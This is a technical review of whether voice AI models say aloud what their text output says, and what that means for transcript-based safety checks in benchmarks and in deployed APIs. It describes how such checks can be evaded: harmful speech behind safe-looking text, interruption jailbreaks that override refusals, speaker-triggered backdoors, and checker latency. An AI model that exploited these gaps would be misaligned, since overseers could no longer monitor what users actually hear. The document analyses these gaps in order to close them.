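*TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Chinese spoken conversation, defines speech–text consistency as 1 minus this rate, counting characters instead of words for Chinese replies. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), another Chinese benchmark, converts the text and the transcript into pinyin, a phonetic spelling of Chinese, and calculates a phoneme error rate. This avoids penalising a model when the recogniser picks the wrong character for the right sound.

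None of these rates accounts for meaning. Suppose a model writes the 20-word sentence "According to the leaflet, the two medicines you just mentioned are not safe to take together on the same day."

| What the transcript of the speech contains | Errors | Word error rate | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word, but with "leaflet" as "leaf let" | One replaced, one added | 10% | None |
| Every word except "not" | One dropped | 5% | Reversed |

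Under word error rate, the harmless spelling difference counts twice as much as the dangerous omission of "not". Counting sounds instead of words doesn't help, because "not" has only three of the sentence's roughly 70 sounds, or about 4 percent. In a 200-word answer, dropping "not" would add only half a percentage point to the word error rate.

### Agreement in twelve and fourteen models

The table converts the consistency scores from Li and colleagues into error rates, so that lower is better in every column. The short replies are answers to factual questions, and the long ones give advice or step-by-step guidance. (*VocalBench-zh* doesn't label the long-reply figures explicitly, but its description of the measure points to them.)

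| Model | TELEVAL, error | VocalBench-zh, short replies | VocalBench-zh, long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.2% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| VocalNet2-8B | not tested | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| VocalNet2-1.7B | not tested | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| VocalNet-ML | not tested | 8.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 5.6% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
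| MiMo-Audio | 68.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| VITA-Audio | not tested | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.1% | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 4.3% | 8.1% | 14.2% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 21.3% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 5.7% | 1.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 1.9% | not tested | not tested |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 16.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Cascade (Whisper, Qwen3-8B, CosyVoice2) | not tested | 1.9% | 0.8% |

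The cascade is a useful baseline because its synthesiser works from the text alone. Its error of 0.8 to 1.9 percent therefore comes from mispronunciation and mistakes by the recogniser. Several end-to-end models do about as well. Qwen2.5-Omni has a slightly lower error than the cascade on long replies, although its talker can draw on more than the text. So access to extra information doesn't necessarily make the speech less faithful on ordinary questions.

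Six of the 14 end-to-end models in *VocalBench-zh* had higher error rates on long replies than on short ones, with four of the six rising above 12 percent, and the other eight had lower rates. The paper's conclusion that agreement needs to improve particularly for long replies therefore applies to fewer than half of the models. Short factual answers can have higher error rates because they contain many names, which are hard to pronounce and recognise, and because a single mistake makes up a larger share of a short answer. The recogniser is unlikely to have caused the large increases on long replies, since it transcribed the cascade's long replies almost perfectly.

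The examples in *VocalBench-zh* show three kinds of failure:

- **Repetition.** Asked how to find water in a desert, MiniCPM-o repeated aloud a sentence about the moisture in plants that appeared once in its text.
- **Omission.** In the same answer, the text advised using a container to collect water during a brief rainfall, but the speech left out the container and the rainfall and said little more than to collect rainwater.
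- **Early stopping.** Step-Audio-2-mini wrote five suggestions for feeding someone who was ill, but its speech broke off partway through the first.

Smaller slips can also produce speech that is fluent but makes no sense. In advice on learning the guitar, MiniCPM-o wrote that chords are the "foundation" of playing, but the recogniser transcribed the spoken word as "skin".

Most refusals are short, so these failures probably affect them less than they affect long answers. The danger is greater when the safe part of a reply comes last. Djanibekov and colleagues noticed that attacked models sometimes gave harmful content first and then added a refusal. If the speech stopped early, the text would contain a refusal that the user never heard. A warning at the end of otherwise reasonable advice could go unheard in the same way.

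Averages also don't show how the errors are spread. For factual questions, *VocalBench-zh* gives a second score that counts an answer as correct only if the text is right and the phoneme error is below 5 percent. Under this rule, Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 91.8 to 80.2 percent and VocalNet-ML's from 42.5 to 22.0 percent. The cascade's score also fell, from 64.5 to 56.6 percent, so part of the drop reflects how strict the limit is for short answers, which can fail on one misheard syllable.

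MiMo-Audio's error was 68.4 percent in one benchmark and below 4 percent in the other, which shows how much the test conditions matter. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues had the models choose the most likely token at every step instead of drawing one at random, which can make a speech model repeat itself in a loop. The audio was also poor, with a quality rating of 1.80, while most other models scored above 3.3. If this explanation is right, removing the randomness doesn't guarantee agreement and may reduce it.

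### Moshi as a synthesiser and in conversation

Moshi's most favourable figure comes from its synthesiser version, whose text runs two seconds ahead of the sound. Défossez and colleagues gave it the text of audiobook passages and transcribed its speech with another recogniser. The word error rate was 4.7 percent on clips of 4 to 10 seconds. On the same test, the dedicated synthesisers VALL-E and NaturalSpeech 3 scored 5.9 and 1.8 percent, though both needed the whole text in advance.

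This figure can't be used to estimate agreement in conversation, where Moshi generates the words as it speaks and the text comes only slightly before the audio. The closest measurement for conversation is the consistency score in the safety part of VoiceAssistant-Eval, where all three versions of Moshi scored well below Freeze-Omni and GPT-4o-Audio. Moshi's rougher voice may also have caused more recognition errors, so its speech may match its text more closely than the scores suggest.

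### The same words in a different tone or voice

Even when the written and spoken replies match word for word, the text doesn't show how the model said the words. For example, "I really shouldn't tell you that" can be a refusal or, in a teasing voice, an invitation to ask again.

Models' wording and tone often diverge, though usually because the voice is flat. *VocalBench-zh* played emotional messages to the models and scored the wording of each reply separately from its tone. Qwen3-Omni's wording was suitably empathetic 98.8 percent of the time, but its tone was suitable only 40.6 percent of the time. The cascade scored similarly, with 97.6 percent for wording and 41.1 percent for tone. No model reached 60 percent for tone. An emotion classifier supplied most of the tone score, so the exact percentages are less certain than the size of the gap. In the tests by Li and colleagues, replies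 with strongly empathetic text also didn't reliably have a suitable emotion in the voice.

The text also doesn't record whose voice the model used. A speech model that can produce any voice might start to imitate the user, which would make impersonation easier. To test for this, Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. They used a speaker-recognition model to compare the voice in each stretch of Moshi's speech with the voices in Moshi's first stretch and the other speaker's first stretch.

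Moshi's voice was closer to its own reference in 10,249 segments and closer to the other speaker's in 133, or 1.3 percent. The share didn't grow over the first 45 seconds of conversation. Kyutai used one actor's voice for Moshi throughout the final stage of training, and Défossez and colleagues credit this with keeping the voice stable. Some of the 133 cases may be mistakes by the speaker-recognition model, and the others weren't necessarily convincing imitations. But nobody in this test was trying to make Moshi change its voice.

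### Deliberate splits

Nobody appears to have demonstrated an attack that makes a model write a safe reply while speaking a harmful one. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) that screening the text that commercial speech models produce with their audio caught 57 to 93 percent of attempts to make them say harmful things. The attempts that got through don't prove that the text and speech disagreed, because the screen may have missed harmful text.

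Related evidence comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden rules planted during training that change a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes compromised speech models that misbehave only for one chosen speaker. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), the attack corrupts one of a model's outputs, such as its label for the speaker's emotion, and is meant to leave others, such as the transcript, correct. Those outputs are all text, so the experiment doesn't show a spoken reply differing from a written one. But deliberately making the two replies disagree would need the same kind of selective corruption, so the lack of a demonstration isn't very reassuring.

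Attackers have also had little reason to keep the written reply safe while making the spoken one harmful. In the attacks on LLaMA-Omni, no filter checked the text, so a harmful written reply was not an obstacle. Keeping the text safe would take extra effort and would help only against a product that relies on a text check.

Finding splits requires scoring both outputs of the same reply. Comparing overall rates isn't enough. Let T be the share of replies with harmful text and V the share with harmful speech. The share d with safe text and harmful speech can then lie anywhere in the range

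max(0, V − T) ≤ d ≤ min(1 − T, V).

If 20 percent of the texts and 20 percent of the spoken replies are harmful, the harmful texts could all belong to the harmful spoken replies, or every harmful spoken reply could have a safe text.

The DuplexJail trials are well suited to testing whether the written and spoken replies agree, because Roh and colleagues monitored the text stream in some trials and transcribed the audio in all of them. After PersonaPlex had written a refusal phrase, an interruption often led to a harmful spoken answer. The text most likely stopped refusing too, but the published scores don't rule out that it continued to refuse in some trials. Researchers could check by having the same judge read the full text stream and the transcript of each trial. They could then listen to every recording where the two verdicts differ, since a speech recogniser that misses one "not" would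 make matching replies appear to disagree.

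## How deployed voice products use transcripts

Most of the agreement scores came from open models, where researchers can inspect both the text and the sound. A company that builds a phone assistant on a commercial voice service receives only the reply's audio and whatever text the service sends with it. The source of that text and the time it arrives limit what a safety check on it can do.

### The text that developers receive

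As of late 2026, OpenAI offers developers two kinds of end-to-end voice model through an application programming interface (API). Its Realtime API runs models such as gpt-realtime-2.1, which take turns with the user. In September, OpenAI added GPT-Live-1, the full-duplex model from ChatGPT Voice. Google offers a similar service, the Live API, whose default model is Gemini 3.8 Live.

| Service | Text of the user's speech | Text of the model's speech |
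|---|---|---|
| Realtime API | Optional, from a separate recogniser | Comes with the audio |
| GPT-Live-1 | Arrives in fragments during the conversation | Arrives in fragments during the conversation |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Optional | Optional |

The origin of the text is clear only for the first entry. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the model "natively provides ASR transcripts and response text" (ASR is automatic speech recognition). That could mean that the model writes the text itself, or only that developers don't have to add a recogniser. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* explains how to switch on both transcripts but doesn't specify which model produces them. In one variant, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, developers can also request summaries of the unspoken reasoning.

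### Why the user transcript can't cause a refusal

In the Realtime API, the recogniser starts when the user's turn ends and runs while the voice model prepares its reply. The transcript may therefore arrive before or after the reply, according to the *Realtime* reference pages, where OpenAI advises developers to treat the transcript as "a rough guide". The voice model works from the audio and never receives the transcript.

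With u for the user's audio, q′ for this transcript, r for the reply text and a for the reply audio, the service computes

p(q′ | u) · p(r, a | u).

The second factor doesn't contain the transcript, q′, because the transcript and the reply are produced separately from the same recording. In a cascade, the reply depends on the transcript, and in chain-of-modality it depends on both the transcript and the recording. Here, even a perfect transcript that arrives early can't make the model refuse. If someone asks how to read a neighbour's email, the application may display the request correctly while the model answers it.

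The developer's software can still act on the transcript. The Realtime API has a setting that detects the end of the user's turn but waits for the software to request a reply. According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, this can be useful for moderation if the developer accepts some extra delay. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a similar check in a proxy, a program that sits between the application and the voice service. The proxy can block a turn based on its transcript before the model processes the request.

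Such a gate stops only requests that look harmful in the transcript, so a request that mentions a bomb would still get through if the recogniser transcribed "bomb" as "van".

A developer could close this gap by replacing the recording with its transcript, since the API lets software delete conversation items and add text messages. The input side would then work like a cascade, but it would lose the user's tone and some of the speed.

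### Asking the same model for a transcript

The recogniser and the voice model can also disagree about ordinary speech. In one example, the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", while the voice model correctly replied about an auto accident. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) offers a way to reduce such mismatches by having the voice model do the transcription too:

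1. The user finishes speaking, and the model starts its spoken reply as usual.
2. The developer's software sends the same model a second request, asking for text only and an exact transcript of the latest turn.
3. The model returns the transcript, which stays outside the conversation.

In OpenAI's examples, this costs 3 to 5 times as much as the separate recogniser if the model receives only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it receives the whole conversation.

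Using the same model to transcribe and reply should help against audio that misleads only a separate recogniser. But the model processes the recording twice, under different instructions, so the transcript doesn't show how the model understood the request when it replied. Noise that pushes the model towards agreeing to a request might leave the transcription correct, or might disturb it too. Earlier turns can also influence the transcript, which helps with a name the user has mentioned before but could lead the model to replace an unclear, unusual word with a more expected one.

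The arrangement looks a little like chain-of-modality because one network produces both the transcript and the reply, but the reply can't draw on the transcript. In OpenAI's sample code the reply starts automatically, so a developer who wanted to check the transcript before allowing a reply would have to change that setting.

### Where the text of the reply comes from

According to OpenAI's API reference, a Realtime model returns "audio plus a transcript" by default. That transcript could reveal a mismatch between the model's internal text and its speech only if it comes from a speech recogniser run on the finished audio, rather than from the internal text itself.

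The public evidence doesn't settle whether the transcript is text the model wrote before speaking or the output of a recogniser run on its audio. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* says that the transcript is usually ready before the user has heard the matching speech. That would be expected if the model wrote the words first, but a recogniser could also get ahead of the listener, because the server generates audio faster than it plays. OpenAI also says that the model lacks the information to align its transcript precisely with its audio. This slightly favours internal text, since many recognisers can time each word.

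OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* advises developers to check the audio itself when exact wording matters, such as when an application has to announce that it is recording a call.

*Bug Report* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a transcript that ended before the speech did. An assistant built on gpt-realtime-2 was supposed to help customers choose device insurance. In one conversation it listed six plans correctly and then offered, unprompted, to cancel a subscription. The logged transcript stopped at the word "I", just before the offer. The developer saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing. A single unconfirmed report can't establish how common the fault is, and this one did not involve a refusal. But the speech continued after the text had stopped, which is worse for a safety check than the *VocalBench-zh* examples, where the speech stopped early.

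When a user interrupts, the Realtime API removes the part of the reply that the user didn't hear. It can't determine where to cut the transcript, so it deletes the whole transcript to keep words the user never heard out of the model's context. This keeps ordinary conversations coherent, but it could weaken a refusal. If a user interrupts after "Sorry, I", the context loses the written refusal and keeps only a fragment of audio. DuplexJail tested other models, so it doesn't show whether deleting the transcript makes interruptions more effective as attacks on OpenAI's models. A developer investigating such an attack may also find no final transcript of the interrupted reply.

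Developers using GPT-Live can check the model's logged text against its speech. If they choose to store a session, they have 30 days to download a recording, with the user in the left channel and the model in the right. They could transcribe the right channel with an independent speech recogniser and compare the result with the logged text. This would reveal many mismatches, but only after the conversation.

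### What the system cards report

OpenAI moderated transcripts of GPT-4o's inputs and outputs, and also used transcripts to test the model. According to a Chinese-language commentary on the system card (2025), it converted written tests to speech, scored the answers mainly from output transcripts, and evaluated the audio directly only where the sound itself mattered, as in voice generation.

GPT-Live has a more elaborate arrangement. According to OpenAI's system card, the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation. If it detects possible harm, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the conversation. OpenAI doesn't specify there how much of this relies on transcripts, although Uberti and Malkani mention that parts of the safety infrastructure work on turns rebuilt from partial transcripts. OpenAI gives no figures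 for how often the checks catch harmful speech or how much of it the user hears first.

It does publish safety scores for the models, and the best possible score is 1. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with its predecessor, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), on recordings from real users and on synthetic speech.

| Subject | AVM, real users | GPT-Live-1, real users | AVM, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
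|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The improvement on illicit behaviour is large, but OpenAI built the real-user test around cases that the older models had handled poorly, which favours any successor. The fall in the emotional reliance score is not statistically significant. The scores also combine the effects of new safety training and of handing difficult work to a text model. As with GPT-4o-Audio's near-perfect refusal rate in VoiceBench, outsiders can't tell how much of the result depends on text.

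Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it tested the older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with a range of safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

### How much a listener hears before a check

A checker that reads the reply text can stop the audio, but it needs some words before it can judge them. Suppose it needs N text tokens, the text appears at R tokens a second, and the text has a head start of b seconds over the sound. If the checker then takes g seconds to decide and cut the audio, the listener hears

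h = max(0, N/R + g − b)

seconds of speech. The table uses three or four text tokens per second of speech, as before, and assumes four tokens for every three words, half a second for the decision, and a reply that is harmful from its first word. One column is for text that keeps pace with the speech, roughly as in Moshi. The other is for text that appears at 12.5 tokens a second with a head start of 0.16 seconds, as in FLM-Audio.

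| Words the checker needs | Heard if text keeps pace with speech | Heard if text runs ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 to 1.8 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 6 | 2.5 to 3.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| 15 | 5.5 to 7.2 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 30 | 10.5 to 13.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The first few seconds of a harmful answer may be harmless, since models, like people, often begin with pleasantries. But a checker that needs 15 words could let through a complete insult or a short dangerous instruction.

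Text that runs ahead of the speech helps more when the harmful part comes later in the reply, because the text's lead keeps growing. If the harmful part starts with the tenth word, a checker that needs 15 harmful words finishes just before the listener hears the first of them. If the text only keeps pace with the speech, the listener hears 5.5 to 7.2 seconds of harmful speech before the checker finishes, wherever the harmful part starts.

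OpenAI's software kit for voice agents runs its output checks every 100 characters by default, and again when the transcript is complete. A hundred characters is about 17 words, or six to eight seconds of speech. An answer shorter than that gets only the final check. One of the kit's examples raises the interval to 500 characters, or roughly half a minute of speech. OpenAI expects that in many cases a check will still stop unsafe speech before the user hears it, because the Realtime API generates text and audio faster than the audio plays.

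GPT-Live probably has less of this margin, because a full-duplex model has to react to the user while it speaks and so can't generate its sound far in advance. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* recommends that most applications run their checks while the conversation continues. If a check finds a problem, the software can send an instruction to stop and refuse, but it can't take back what the caller has already heard. Actions are easier to control, because the software can hold back a refund or a booking until the check has passed.

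A developer who needs to approve speech before the caller hears it can hold the audio in a buffer, release each segment after its transcript passes, and discard it if the transcript is missing or late. If the text keeps pace with the speech, waiting for 15 words to check would delay the start of a reply by 5.5 to 7.2 seconds, which removes the speed advantage over a cascade. A pause can also split one answer into two segments, so the first may pass before the model has generated the harmful part. Discarded speech also stays in the model's context, so the model may continue as if the caller had heard it.

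None of this catches harmful speech whose text looks safe, and the speech of several open models strayed from their text on long replies.

### A safety label before the reply

The wait would almost disappear if the checker needed only one token. Kumar, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni to write a label, safe or unsafe, before anything else. They call the method CASA (Classification Augmented with Safety Attention). For a request x, a label c and a reply y, the model computes

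p(c | x) · ∏ p(yᵢ | x, c, y before i).

Unlike the Realtime API's user transcript, the label is in the model's context and can cause a refusal.

The training data contained about 6,200 harmful questions with refusals and 10,000 harmless ones with answers, all as text. A small added module compares the hidden states of the request with those of a sentence warning of a malicious query, and produces a score v between 0 and 1. When the trained model answers a request, the program allows only the labels "unsafe" and "safe" at the first position. It gives "unsafe" the score v and "safe" the score 1 − v, so the module largely decides the label.

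Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 176 harmful questions, using recordings with the harmful words spelled letter by letter. The table gives attack success rates for tests without extra safety instructions.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Omni | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.3% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary safety training | 71.0% | 25.0% |
| Circuit Breaker, which disrupts harmful internal representations | 2.3% | 24.4% |
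| Label without the added module | 61.9% | not tested |
| CASA | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The safety training used only text, but its effect carried over to audio. Writing a label accounted for little of the improvement. Without the added module, the smaller model complied 61.9 percent of the time, and with only 176 questions, the difference from ordinary safety training could be due to chance. Most of the protection came from a better detector that reads the model's hidden states. This fits *AEGIS*, which found that models often contain information about harm that doesn't affect their answers.

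The method also worked when Kumar and colleagues forced the models to begin their replies with words of agreement. The original model then gave harmful answers 65 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the length of the opening, while the CASA version gave none.

The audio test covers one kind of attack, and none of the recordings contained noise fitted to the model. A language model judged the responses, so the result is weak evidence of what Qwen2.5-Omni would say aloud after writing "unsafe". The tests of ordinary usefulness used text and images, so they don't show how often CASA would refuse a harmless spoken request. A full-duplex model might also write its one label before the harmful end of a request arrives, as in LateIntent-Bench, so it would need to write a new label whenever the user added something.

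A product could also hold the audio until such a label arrived. The user would then hear none of a reply marked unsafe, and the delay would be a fraction of a second.

### A text model behind the voice

A voice system can also bring in text by sending the request to a separate text model while the conversation continues. MoshiRAG, a version of Moshi that looks up facts, does this when it predicts a special token. The system sends the conversation so far to a back end that reads and writes only text, taking the user's words from a speech recogniser and Moshi's words from its inner monologue. Moshi fills the wait with a short acknowledgement or a rough first answer. It then receives the back end's text and uses it for the rest of the reply.

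This gives a text model the harmful request in writing, which Moshi's own design never does. Kyutai's *Model Card for MoshiRAG* accordingly describes the risks as "minimized" if the back end has proper safeguards. Kyutai gives no refusal rates to support this.

The design leaves at least two ways around the safeguards. First, Moshi controls when the back end is consulted, so it may answer a harmful request without consulting it, or start a rough answer before the text arrives. Second, even when the back end refuses, Moshi receives the refusal as reference material. Moshi was trained to use such material for facts, and a refusal in it may or may not lead Moshi to decline.

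GPT-Live similarly hands harder questions and tasks to a text model, and OpenAI says that work reflects the text model's safety training. In the API, developers choose the text model, which can come from another company, so the safety of delegated work can vary between products that use the same voice model. OpenAI tested GPT-Live only with delegation switched on. Repeating the tests with it off would show how many refusals come from the voice model itself.
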